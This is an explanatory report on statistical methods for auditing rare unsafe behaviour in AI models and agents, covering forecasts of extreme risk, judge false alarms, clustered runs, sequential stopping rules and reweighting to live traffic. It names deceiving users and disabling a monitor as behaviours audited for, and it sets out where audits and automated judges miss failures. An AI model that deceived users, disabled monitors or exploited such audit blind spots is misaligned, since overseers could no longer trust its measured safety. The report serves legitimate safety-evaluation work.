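Sampling one response to each of the 1,000 test prompts would probably reveal no failures, but the forecast is that a deployment of 100,000 prompts will include a prompt that fails in about 1 of every 12 responses.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how many prompts will exceed a chosen level of risk, and the chance of at least one failure across the whole deployment. That chance can be high even when no single prompt is very risky. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, there is a 63% chance of at least one failure.

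The forecasts were tested on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. Each forecast used a sample of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the risk of the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000. Misses could be very large, since the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They are therefore useful as central estimates, but they aren't upper confidence bounds.

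Most of these tests measured the chance of one fixed sentence, which takes little computation but ignores every other way of giving the same harmful answer. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 responses to each prompt and searched them for a keyword that indicated harm. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, though the risks in this test were much higher. Angell and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to estimate each prompt's risk with less computation, and their forecasts for unseen prompts were accurate. However, they split their reworded requests at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both the prompts used to make the forecasts and those used to test them.

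### What the forecast can miss

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains where the errors in these forecasts come from. The method treats the riskiest of 1,000 prompts as a roughly 1-in-1,000 prompt, but on the logarithmic scale of the fit it is rarer than that on average. This pushes the forecast upward, because the fitted line tends to exaggerate how fast risk grows with the number of prompts. Depending on the distribution of the risk scores, the true relationship may also curve away from a straight line, which can add an error in either direction.

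The more serious error occurs when the test lacks a rare kind of prompt that appears in deployment. Suppose that 1 prompt in 20,000 is written in an obscure dialect, and the model fails on half of these. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of including none of them, so the auditor would still forecast an 8.3% chance of failure for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts in the example above. Deployment would include about five of the dialect prompts, each with a 50% chance of failure. A better formula wouldn't help, because the scores on ordinary prompts carry no information about the dialect.

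This seems to happen with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the forecast to user messages marked as toxic, measuring the chance that the response began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In an example they chose to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, even though it extrapolated from 250 prompts to only 2,050. Jones and colleagues probably had better results because a single model generated all their requests for each substance from one instruction, whereas real users' messages are more varied.

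Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that forecasts of its failures become accurate. In two purpose-built settings, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60. On the toxic messages, a gentler version reduced it by a median factor of 3.3. Developers could use this method, but an auditor who receives a finished model has to look for the missing kinds of prompt instead. The auditor could list the languages, topics and tools that occur in real use, and test a minimum number of prompts from each.

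### When almost every flag is false

All these methods can require judging thousands of outputs, so an automated judge has to label most of them. Its false alarms matter far more for such rare behaviors than at a 1% unsafe rate. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the judge has an excellent specificity of 99.9%, meaning it wrongly flags 1 safe output in 1,000. Among a million randomly sampled outputs, a judge that missed nothing would flag all 100 unsafe ones and about 1,000 safe ones. Only about one flag in eleven would be correct, and the raw flag rate would be about 11 times the true rate.

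An auditor can correct this with a reasonable amount of work by carefully reviewing a random sample of the flagged outputs. If the auditor reviews 300 of the 1,100 and confirms 27, the estimate is 27/300 × 1,100 = 99 unsafe outputs per million, with a 95% interval of roughly 70 to 130. A second judge could reduce the work further. Xun and colleagues, for example, had GPT-6 Sol recheck every flag for two behaviors that a text search couldn't recognize. If a second judge kept 95% of the real flags and rejected 95% of the false ones, 145 would remain, few enough for the auditor to review them all. This assumes that the two judges don't make the same mistakes.

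The reviews can't show how many failures the judge misses. Even if reviewers found no failures in 300 unflagged outputs, nearly 10,000 unflagged failures could remain among the million. The auditor can test the judge on confirmed failures from an altered model, but this measures only the judge's sensitivity to the kinds of failure that model produces. The report should therefore describe the result as the rate of failures that the judge can detect.

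False alarms distort the estimate even more in importance sampling, because safe outputs usually have much larger weights than unsafe ones. In the example where the altered model fails half the time, an unsafe output has a weight of 0.0002, while a typical safe one has a weight of about 2. Wrongly flagging one safe output among the 500 adds 2/500 = 0.004 to the estimate, 40 times the true rate. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, this would happen in about 22% of tests.

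The auditor should review the flagged outputs with the largest weights first. If there are too many to review, the auditor can sample them with probability proportional to their weight, then multiply the flagged outputs' share of the estimate by the proportion of the sample that reviewers confirm.

The extreme-value forecast has a similar weakness, since it depends on only ten prompts. Suppose the auditor samples 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the model never fails. The same judge would still flag at least one response for about 95 of the prompts, giving each an apparent failure rate of 1% or more. The ten prompts that looked riskiest would all look that way because of judge errors, and the auditor would extrapolate from them to an alarming forecast. Reviewing the flagged responses before choosing the ten prompts prevents this, and here takes only about 100 reviews.

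### Who can use which method

These methods require different levels of access to the model. The developer can use any of them, and so can anyone testing an open model, whose *parameters* (the numbers that define the model) are public. An outside auditor of a commercial model can often only send prompts and read responses, like a customer.

| Method | Rarity it addresses | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
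| Plain repeated sampling | Rare responses | Ordinary use |
| Importance sampling with an altered model | Rare responses | Output probabilities from both versions, and usually the parameters |
| Splitting | Rare responses | A way to continue partial responses; the more precise version also needs the model's internal activity |
| Extrapolation between models | Rare responses | Next-token probabilities from both versions |
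| Importance sampling over prompts | Rare prompts | Ordinary use and a known distribution of prompts |
| Extreme-value forecast | Rare prompts | Output probabilities, or ordinary use with many responses per prompt |

An outside auditor without this access could ask the developer to run importance sampling and hand over the flagged outputs with their importance weights. The auditor could then review the outputs, but would still depend on the developer for the weights and the choice of altered model.

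An auditor can partly check a developer's reported failure rate by plain sampling. If the reported rate for a prompt is 1 in 10,000, the auditor can draw 30,000 ordinary responses and expect about three failures if the rate is correct. Ten or more confirmed failures would almost certainly mean that the reported rate is too low. A judge with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would flag about 33 of these responses, and reviewing them carefully would take about 66 of the 600 available hours. For a reported rate of 1 in a million, the same check would need three million responses and about 3,000 reviews.

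## Dependent items, repeated looks and several claims

An ordinary confidence bound is valid when the verdicts are independent, the sample size is fixed in advance and the report makes a single claim. Many audits meet none of these conditions. They include several runs of the same task, the auditor checks the results as they come in, and the report makes claims about many behaviors. Any of these can make the ordinary bound too low.

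### Ten runs of the same task

Suppose the auditor's 300 transcripts come from 30 randomly chosen tasks with ten runs each. If one task contains a tempting shortcut, an agent that takes it once will probably take it again, so the auditor learns less from a second run of that task than from a run of a new one.

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this dependence as the share of the total variation in verdicts that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 for agent B in the earlier example, which has the same chance of failing on every scenario, and 1 for agent A, which always fails on some scenarios and never fails on the rest.

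The *design effect* is the factor by which dependence increases the variance of an estimate, an idea that *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. With *m* transcripts per task, it is

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

If the within-task correlation ρ is 0.3, ten runs per task give a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The effective sample size is then 300/3.7, or about 81, and a confidence interval is √3.7 ≈ 1.9 times as wide as for 300 independent transcripts. If the audit finds no unsafe transcripts, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the unsafe rate of about 3/81 = 3.7% instead of 1%.

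The 3.7% is only an approximation, because the design effect describes variance and a sample with no failures has none. Kaur calls the substitution a first-order heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own failure chance drawn from a beta distribution. Under that model, the bound is 2.3%. If instead about a tenth of tasks fail a third of the time and the rest never fail, ρ is still 0.3 but the bound is 3.1%. Both bounds are below 3.7%, so the approximation is cautious if ρ is 0.3.

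A clean audit can't confirm that, because ρ cannot be estimated when every verdict is the same. The auditor has to take ρ from earlier audits or from a similar but more common behavior. With no assumption about ρ, the auditor can count only the 30 tasks, and the bound rises to 9.5%.

Published values suggest that 0.3 is near the low end for agents. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, a test of tool use and reasoning, and between 0.50 and 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests retrieval across documents. Most of the agents ran 64 times on each question. These figures describe correct answers rather than safe behavior, which may cluster differently. At ρ = 0.7, the 300 transcripts would be equivalent to 41 independent ones.

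Kaur gives an example of how a report can obscure the rate per response. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 described 328 harmful prompts with five sampled responses each, and reported four cases in which a response was judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Four of 328 prompts is 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive responses, and the card didn't report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful responses, the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

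### When clustering matters

Whether the auditor needs to correct for clustering depends on the claim and on how the sample was drawn. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that clustering is a matter of design. It affects sampling error when the researcher first samples some clusters from a larger population and then units within them.

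If the agent will only ever perform the 30 tasks, and the runs of each task are independent, 300 clean runs support the 1% bound for the average rate over those tasks. The higher bounds apply when the 30 tasks represent many others. Similarly, a simple random sample of 300 from the 20,000 transcripts needs no correction for a claim about those 20,000, even if the developer wrote many of the scenarios from shared templates, but it does need one for a claim about future scenarios from new templates.

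### More tasks or more runs

For a fixed number of reviews, more tasks always give a more precise estimate of the overall rate. With *k* tasks and *n* transcripts in total, the variance of the estimated rate is

*p*(1 − *p*) × [ρ/*k* + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

Extra runs of the same tasks reduce only the second term. This table shows what 300 clean reviews support when ρ is 0.3:

| Tasks × runs | Effective sample size | Quick upper bound | Beta-binomial bound |
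|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 1 | 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 × 3 | 188 | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| 60 × 5 | 136 | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| 30 × 10 | 81 | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| 10 × 30 | 31 | 9.7% | 4.5% |

Mustahsan and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a budget of 400 runs. When tasks differ strongly, 100 questions with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 questions with 40 runs each.

Repeated runs make more sense when new tasks are expensive. If each new task costs *c*₁ to build and each review costs *c*₂, the most efficient number of runs per task is about

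√((*c*₁/*c*₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

Suppose building a new task takes eight hours, reviewing each run takes two, and the auditor has 600 hours in total. The formula gives three runs per task. The auditor then has time for 42 tasks, for an effective sample size of 79, compared with 60 for one run per task and 57 for ten.

The benefit of rerunning a fixed set of questions also levels off quickly. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), running every question twice cuts the variance by a third and running each four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Repeated runs are still necessary to measure how often a particular prompt fails.

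### Correcting the interval

The two usual treatments are cluster-robust standard errors and hierarchical models. A cluster-robust calculation adds up the deviations from the overall rate within each task before squaring them. Apart from a negligible adjustment, Miller's formula is

SE² = (1/*n*²) Σ_*c* [Σ_*i* (*y_ic* − *ȳ*)]²,

where *y_ic* is 1 if run *i* of task *c* is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and *ȳ* is the overall unsafe rate.

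Suppose 15 of the 300 transcripts are unsafe. The ordinary standard error is 1.3 percentage points. If ten of the unsafe transcripts come from one task and five from another, the cluster-robust standard error is 3.6 points. If they come from 15 different tasks, it is 0.9 points. The auditor doesn't need to know ρ, because the cluster-robust formula directly uses the number of unsafe transcripts in each task.

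Miller found that the correction varied widely between real benchmarks. For DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. For RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. For MGSM, which has the same 250 math questions in each of ten languages, it was 1.9 times as large, which implies a ρ of about 0.28.

A hierarchical model treats each task's failure probability as a draw from a common distribution and estimates both the average and the spread. The beta-binomial model above is a simple example. Hierarchical models can also handle several levels, such as runs within tasks and tasks within code repositories, and can estimate failure probabilities for individual tasks. They require an assumption about the shape of the distribution, which matters most when failures are few. The cluster-robust method requires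 fewer assumptions, but it needs many tasks to be reliable and gives a standard error of zero when there are no failures.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in their answers, used a hierarchical model and checked its standard errors with a method that accounts for clustering by prompt. For one outcome, the design effect was 6.06 and the effective sample size was 396, which implies about 2,400 answers. The study did not apply the design effect when comparing models, because every model had answered the same prompts. Differences between prompts then largely cancel out, and the analyst should compare the models prompt by prompt.

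Clustering still matters in such comparisons if the prompts come in groups. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on ten tasks from each of 40 code repositories. When they treated the tasks as independent, they wrongly declared at least one system better than another in 18.8% of the simulations. Grouping tasks by repository reduced this to 3.5%.

### Stopping when the result looks good

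Suppose the auditor wants to show that the unsafe rate is below 5% and can review up to 300 independent transcripts. The ordinary upper bound drops below 5% after 59 reviews with no failures, 93 with one, 124 with two, and so on up to 286 with eight. Each of these is a valid plan if the auditor chooses it beforehand.

An auditor who checks after every review and stops as soon as the bound drops below 5% is using all nine plans at once. A model with a true rate of exactly 5% will then pass about 15% of the time, three times the stated error. Any one plan passes this model at most 5% of the time, but lucky streaks can produce passes at different points, and the auditor stops at the first. If the auditor could keep reviewing indefinitely, the model would be certain to pass eventually.

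*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about two-sided intervals, which guarantee coverage when the sample size is fixed in advance but may lose it when the data determine when to stop. The error rate is inflated just as much when an honest auditor stops early to save money.

### A planned second stage

If one extra look is enough, the auditor can build it into the plan. For a limit of 2%, the plan could be:

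1. Review 157 transcripts. If all are safe, the model passes.
2. If exactly one is unsafe, review another 143. The model passes only if all of these are safe.
3. In every other case, the audit has not established the claim.

A model with a true failure rate of 2% passes 4.9% of the time, counting both routes to a pass. The plan needs fewer reviews on average than a single large sample. If the true rate is 0.5%, the model passes 63% of the time after an average of 208 reviews. A fixed plan of 236 reviews with one failure allowed passes the same model 67% of the time, and a fixed plan of 149 reviews with no failures allowed passes it only 47% of the time.

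The auditor must follow the plan exactly. Looking at the results after 100 reviews does no harm if it doesn't affect how the audit proceeds, but stopping there because they look good would add another way to pass.

### Betting against a rate

An *e-process* allows the auditor to look after every review and stop at any time. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the unsafe rate is some value θ. The auditor starts with a balance of 1 and updates it after each verdict:

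*E_t* = *E_t*₋₁ × [1 + λ_*t*(θ − *y_t*)],

where *y_t* is 1 if transcript *t* is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The stake λ_*t* controls the size of the bet. The auditor can change it from one review to the next but must set it before seeing the next verdict, and it must be small enough that the balance never becomes negative.

A safe verdict raises the balance slightly and an unsafe one lowers it considerably. If the true rate is θ, the gains and losses cancel out on average. If it is higher, the balance tends to shrink. In either case, the chance that the balance *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20 (Ville's inequality), so the auditor can reject θ at the 5% level whenever the balance reaches 20. *CELEUS* (2026), which applies e-processes to language-model evaluation, gives the general rule of rejecting once the process reaches 1/α for an error rate of α.

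With a limit of 5% and a constant stake of 0.5, each safe verdict multiplies the balance by 1.025 and each unsafe one by 0.525. The balance reaches 20 after 122 clean reviews, 149 reviews with one failure, or 203 with three. The corresponding fixed plans need 59, 93 and 153 reviews, so this auditor needs 50 to 63 more reviews to be able to stop at any time. A higher stake shortens a clean audit, but each failure then reduces the balance more. At the highest possible stake, the model passes after 59 clean reviews and a single failure reduces the balance to zero, which is the same as the zero-failure plan.

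To get a range of plausible rates, the auditor runs one e-process for every possible θ and, at each look, keeps the values that have not been rejected. The resulting intervals form a *confidence sequence*, which contains the true rate at every look in at least 95% of audits. A sequence with both upper and lower limits also needs bets that the rate is higher than θ.

Ameur and colleagues combine this with the two-phase estimate from the section on automated judges. They replace *y_t* with the judge-based prediction for a transcript plus its weighted correction. The auditor can change the chances of review as verdicts come in, as long as each chance is known, stays above a fixed minimum and depends only on earlier results and what is visible about the current transcript before review. The stakes have to stay below that minimum because rarely reviewed transcripts produce large corrections. If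 the minimum is 5%, every stake has to be below 0.05, so evidence builds up slowly.

In their monitoring experiment, they simulated 200 streams of up to 3,000 agent runs and recalculated the intervals after every run. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5% of the streams, compared with 99.5% for the confidence sequence. However, the confidence sequence was wider on average at the final look.

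The guarantee requires a frozen agent and independently drawn tasks. It does not hold if the developer updates the agent during the audit, or if the auditor treats ten runs of one task as ten separate observations. In the 30-task example, the auditor could instead update the balance once per task, using the share of that task's runs that were unsafe.

### Letting earlier verdicts guide the next review

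A confidence sequence also lets the auditor use earlier verdicts to choose the next item. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) develops such a method for checking labels in a fixed dataset. Its main case is a set of 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya that determine conservation payments.

At each step, the method predicts the error rate in every stratum from the verdicts so far. It then selects a stratum at random, favoring large ones with uncertain labels, and an expert checks one record from it. As in the earlier risk-weighted designs, every unchecked record still has some chance of being selected, and weighting corrects for the unequal chances. The audit stops when the interval is narrow enough.

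The researchers already knew the correct labels, so they could simulate each audit 100 times. The target was a margin of 2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence:

| Dataset | Adaptive selection | Random selection | Reviews saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan wildlife records | 603 | 814 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10N (images) | 790 | 980 | 19% |
| ReImageNet (images) | 1,394 | 1,539 | 9% |
| CleanCoNLL (text) | 281 | 293 | 4% |

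Both columns show the median number of reviews with the same confidence sequence, so the difference comes only from choosing records adaptively. The better sequence itself mattered more in Kenya, where an older one needed 4,021 reviews. For more complicated scores, such as a measure of species diversity, adaptive selection reduced the number of reviews by 36% to 71%.

The smallest saving from adaptive selection, 12 reviews on CleanCoNLL, is probably the most relevant to safety audits. The sample size Lin and colleagues give for an ordinary interval on that dataset implies that about 1.2% of its labels were wrong, which is close to the unsafe rates discussed here. An older method reached the target with a median of 233 reviews, but a quarter of its audits did not reach it within 5,000. A fixed sample with an ordinary interval would also have needed fewer reviews for ReImageNet (748) and CleanCoNLL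 (119), but that comparison assumes that the auditor knows the true variance in advance.

Lin and colleagues also tested a Bayesian version that uses a model of labeling errors. For the species-diversity score, it needed 250 reviews, compared with 500 under random selection. Its intervals contained the true value at the stopping point in 96 of 100 audits, but they contained it from start to finish in only 71. The method worked well with the stopping rule they tested, but it gives no guarantee for an auditor who stops at another point.

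### Election audits

The *risk-limiting audit*, used in elections, is an established model for an audit that continues until the evidence is strong enough. Election officials examine a random sample of paper ballots by hand to test whether the reported winner really won. The Carter Center's guide to these audits explains that officials stop if the sample strongly supports the reported outcome. Otherwise they draw another sample, and may continue until they have recounted every ballot. Either the law or officials set the required confidence beforehand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Election Administration*.

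Three California counties piloted risk-limiting audits in 2008, and the method has since spread to statewide elections. In November 2026, Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit, of a U.S. Senate race with a margin of nearly 1.2 million votes out of about 10 million (Houston Public Media, *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election*, 2026). The same month, Pennsylvania counties audited the state's race for governor by recounting randomly selected batches of ballots and comparing the results with the machine totals.

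The betting rule works here too. *RiLACS* (2021) builds risk-limiting audits on confidence sequences and shows how officials can use the reported vote totals to set the stakes. Suppose the reported result of a two-candidate race is 56% to 44%. Officials bet against the possibility that the reported winner got only half the votes, multiplying the balance by 1.12 for each ballot for the winner and by 0.88 for each ballot for the loser. If the reported result is right, the balance reaches 20 after roughly 420 ballots on average. With a margin of one percentage point, it would take about 60,000 ballots.

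AI auditors can directly copy the practices of fixing the required confidence and stopping rule before the audit and of making the random selection public. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026), ten employees took turns rolling ten-sided dice on a livestream to generate the number that determined the sample. If a developer and an auditor did the same, neither could choose convenient transcripts.

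The full recount is harder to copy in an AI audit. Election officials can get a definite answer from a recount when sampling fails, but an AI auditor can rarely afford to review every transcript. An AI audit therefore needs a rule for what happens when the money runs out, and the safest rule is to leave the claim unestablished. Even a careful review would settle the question less well than a recount does, because an agent's reasoning is usually harder to interpret than a marked ballot.

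### Twenty behaviors in the same sample

Suppose reviewers check 300 independent transcripts for 20 behaviors, such as deceiving the user or disabling a monitor, and find none of them. Taken separately, each behavior's rate has a 95% upper bound of 1%. But each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. If the errors were independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 bounds was too low could be as high as 64%.

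For a statement that covers all 20 at once, the auditor can divide the 5% error among them, which is known as the *Bonferroni correction*. Each behavior gets an error of 0.25%, and its bound becomes

1 − 0.0025^(1/300) ≈ 2.0%.

The joint claim is therefore that all 20 rates are below about 2.0%, not 1%. The bound rises slowly as the list grows, reaching 2.5% for 100 behaviors. The error can also be divided unequally. Giving half of it to the most serious behavior and dividing the rest evenly among the other 19 would produce a bound of 1.2% for that behavior and 2.2% for each of the others.

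An auditor can get a 1% bound for all 20 behaviors by choosing in advance to make a single claim about the share of transcripts that show *any* of them. If all 300 transcripts are clean, that share is below 1% with 95% confidence, and so is the share for each behavior, because no behavior can be more common than the whole group. But if one minor behavior turns up in 15 transcripts, the bound for the group rises to between 7% and 8%, and the single claim gives no better bound for the other 19. With separate claims, each of those 19 would still have a bound of 2.0%.

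Arawjo warns that corrections such as Bonferroni can be too conservative when an analyst compares many models on the same items, because the results are strongly related. For 20 unrelated rare behaviors, the Bonferroni correction is barely conservative.

An audit can also combine several claims with repeated looks. The auditor then runs a separate confidence sequence for each claim and gives each sequence a share of the error. With 20 claims and equal shares, a balance has to reach 400 instead of 20.

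### Behaviors noticed while reading

Kaur recommends that developers register their harm categories, target rates, sampling strategy and decision criteria before the evaluation informs a release. Reviewers will still notice behaviors that nobody listed. Dividing the allowed error among 20 named behaviors doesn't account for these, because nobody can count the behaviors a reviewer might have noticed.

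The estimated rate of a behavior noticed this way tends to be too high. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated odd behaviors, each present in 0.3% of transcripts. In a sample of 300 transcripts, each behavior will appear about once on average, but there is a 90% chance that at least one of them will appear five or more times. A reviewer who notices that behavior and reports a rate of 5/300, or 1.7%, overstates its true rate by a factor of more than five.

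The five transcripts still prove that the behavior occurs, and if it is serious, the developer should investigate immediately. To estimate how common it is, the auditor defines the behavior in writing and draws a random sample from the unread transcripts. The original 300 can help with the definition but should not count toward the estimate.

In *Finite-sample certification of coverage regret for budgeted document selection*, Serdyukova (2026) proves a general version of this for choosing documents for an AI system's knowledge base. An analyst can use a pilot to pick a candidate set, discard competitors and decide which groups to sample more heavily. An independent audit then gives valid bounds on how far the chosen set falls short of the best one, provided the analyst fixed those choices without seeing the audit's relevance labels. A safety auditor can likewise use the first sample to find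 the stratum where a newly noticed behavior seems most common, then oversample that stratum in the second.

The auditor has to reserve part of the review budget for the second sample. If 200 of 300 reviews go to the first sample and 100 to the second, the joint bound for 20 listed behaviors, when none appears in the first sample, is about 3.0%, up from 2.0% with all 300 reviews. If a newly noticed behavior doesn't appear in the fresh 100, its own bound is also about 3.0%. Testing three new behaviors together would raise that to 4.0% each, because the auditor must again divide the error, but only among the three chosen for confirmation, not everything reviewers might have noticed.

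## From item verdicts to a claim about the population

Suppose the auditor has followed the plan of 60 flagged and 240 unflagged reviews and now has 300 verdicts:

| Group | Share of the 20,000 | Reviewed | Safe | Unsafe | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 2% | 60 | 33 | 24 | 3 |
| Unflagged | 98% | 240 | 238 | 0 | 2 |

### From the verdicts to a bound

The auditor weights each group by its share of the population. If all five undetermined transcripts are safe, the estimated unsafe rate is

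0.02 × 24/60 + 0.98 × 0/240 = 0.8%.

If all five are unsafe, it is

0.02 × 27/60 + 0.98 × 2/240 = 1.7%.

Almost all of the difference comes from the two undetermined transcripts in the unflagged group. Each stands for about 82 transcripts, while each flagged transcript stands for fewer than seven. Together the two add as much to the estimate as the 24 confirmed failures do.

For the upper bound, the auditor adds separate bounds for the two groups, as in the earlier comparison of sampling plans:

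| | Undetermined counted as safe | Undetermined counted as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated unsafe rate | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Bound for flagged transcripts | 214 | 234 |
| Bound for unflagged transcripts | 299 | 584 |
| Upper bound on the unsafe rate | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| The same, if reviewers miss one unsafe transcript in five | 3.2% | 5.1% |

The last row divides the bound by 0.8, which assumes that reviewers miss the same share of failures in both groups. They may well do worse on unflagged transcripts, since a failure subtle enough for the judge to miss is probably harder for a person to see too. If reviewers catch 80% of flagged failures but only 50% of unflagged ones, the 2.6% becomes 4.3%.

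If the reviewers' 80% sensitivity is estimated from only 20 planted transcripts, as in the earlier example, the auditor needs three bounds, one for each of the two groups and one for the sensitivity, and can split the 5% chance of error equally among them. The resulting upper bound is about 5%, even with the undetermined transcripts counted as safe.

Dobi and colleagues suggest other ways to combine sampling error with uncertainty about the labels, including the bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate on many random resamples of the data. The bootstrap works when failures are plentiful, but here every resample of the 240 unflagged verdicts would contain no failures, so it would show no uncertainty in the unflagged group's failure rate.

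The auditor should publish both columns of the table, because averaging them would assume that half of the undetermined transcripts are unsafe, which the reviews don't support.

### Where the next 100 reviews should go

Sampling error in the unflagged group is the largest source of uncertainty, adding 1.5 percentage points to the bound. The two undetermined transcripts in that group add 1.4 points. Missed failures add 0.6 points if reviewers catch 80% of failures. In the flagged group, sampling error adds 0.3 points and the three undetermined transcripts add 0.1.

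If the auditor gets another 200 hours, enough for 100 ordinary reviews, the best first step is therefore to spend longer on the two undetermined unflagged transcripts. The table assumes that ten hours on each shows both to be safe. It also assumes that new reviews find the same share of flagged transcripts unsafe as before, no failures among unflagged transcripts, and no new undetermined cases.

| Use of the 200 hours | Bound, undetermined as safe | Bound, undetermined as unsafe |
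|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| 100 more flagged reviews | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| 100 more unflagged reviews | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| 20 hours on the two undetermined transcripts, then 90 more unflagged reviews | 2.2% | 2.3% |

Even if one of the two turned out to be unsafe, the last plan would give a bound of 2.7% to 2.8%.

These figures assume the auditor planned the extra reviews from the start. An auditor who wants the option to stop at the first bound can split the 5% error equally between the two looks, and the last row then becomes 2.4% to 2.5%.

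### What the bound covers

The bound applies to the list of 20,000 recorded transcripts from which the auditor drew the sample. If the developer had left out 400 crashed runs that nobody could recover, all 400 might be unsafe, and the bound for all 20,400 runs would rise from 2.6% to about 4.5%. Extending the claim to new scenarios requires a reason to think the 20,000 transcripts are a fair sample of them, plus the correction for clustering if many of the transcripts share a template.

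The claim also applies only to one version of the model with one set of instructions, tools and safeguards, and to one rule for reaching a verdict. Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the scoring rule and the way harm is elicited, as well as on the model.

With those limits, the auditor could write:

"We reviewed 300 of 20,000 recorded runs of model version 4.2, one run per scenario, chosen at random within two groups. We estimate that 0.8% to 1.7% of the 20,000 were unsafe under the attached rubric, depending on how we classify five runs that we could not settle. With 95% confidence, at most 4.1% were unsafe, or 5.1% if our reviewers missed one unsafe run in five."

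### Reweighting to the traffic mix

Most readers care about what the model will do in use, where the mix of tasks is different. If the auditor has a rate for each category of task, the deployment rate is

Σ *w_c* × *p_c*,

where *w_c* is category *c*'s share of real traffic and *p_c* is its unsafe rate in the test.

A simpler, hypothetical audit covers two equally common categories, and reviewers check 150 randomly chosen transcripts from each. They find no unsafe transcripts among the programming tasks and six (4%) among tasks in which the agent manages a user's accounts. The 97.5% upper confidence bounds on the unsafe rates are 2.4% and 8.5%, respectively.

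| Traffic mix (programming, accounts) | Estimated unsafe rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% (the test) | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| 90%, 10% | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| 10%, 90% | 3.6% | 7.9% |

Moving from the test mix to mostly programming cuts the estimate by a factor of five but the bound by less than half, because 150 clean reviews are too few to rule out many failures in programming. An auditor who knows the traffic mix beforehand should put more reviews in the dominant category. If the mix isn't known, the auditor can record each transcript's category so that others can reweight the results later. Dobi and colleagues similarly store how each sampled item's views divide among countries and parts of the platform.

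Reweighting can't supply a rate for a category that the test left out. Suppose 5% of traffic is in languages that the test didn't include. If the auditor assumes nothing about those languages, every response in them could be unsafe, and the 3.0% bound rises to 7.9%. It may be reasonable to assume that the model behaves about as well in them as in the tested languages, but the auditor has to state and defend that assumption. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result on one distribution of prompts puts no upper limit on the harm rate under another, unless something links the two.

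Reweighting also assumes that test items resemble real ones within each category. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, as she notes, and the benchmarks could be closer to what real attackers write.

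### Test rates and live rates compared

OpenAI has published an unusually direct comparison of rates in tests and in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, covering 20 kinds of misbehavior. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, they compared three rates:

- The first is the failure rate on "challenging prompts", which OpenAI collected from real traffic because earlier models had failed on them.
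- The second is a forecast from replays. The researchers drew random conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next response.
- The third is the rate in live traffic from one to three weeks after release.

An automated judge graded the replayed and live responses. The table gives unsafe responses per 100,000 for six of the nine categories that have all three rates:

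| Category | Challenging prompts | Forecast from replays | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16,900 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6,700 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5,700 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 2,900 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 0 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

OpenAI chose the test prompts for being hard, so high test rates are expected. No single correction converts them into live rates, because the test rate is about 1,200 times the live rate for graphic violence and 61 times for sexual content, but below the live rate for extremism. Changes in the test rate over time can also mislead. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the test rate for non-violent wrongdoing fell from 7.7% to 0.0%, but the live rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000.

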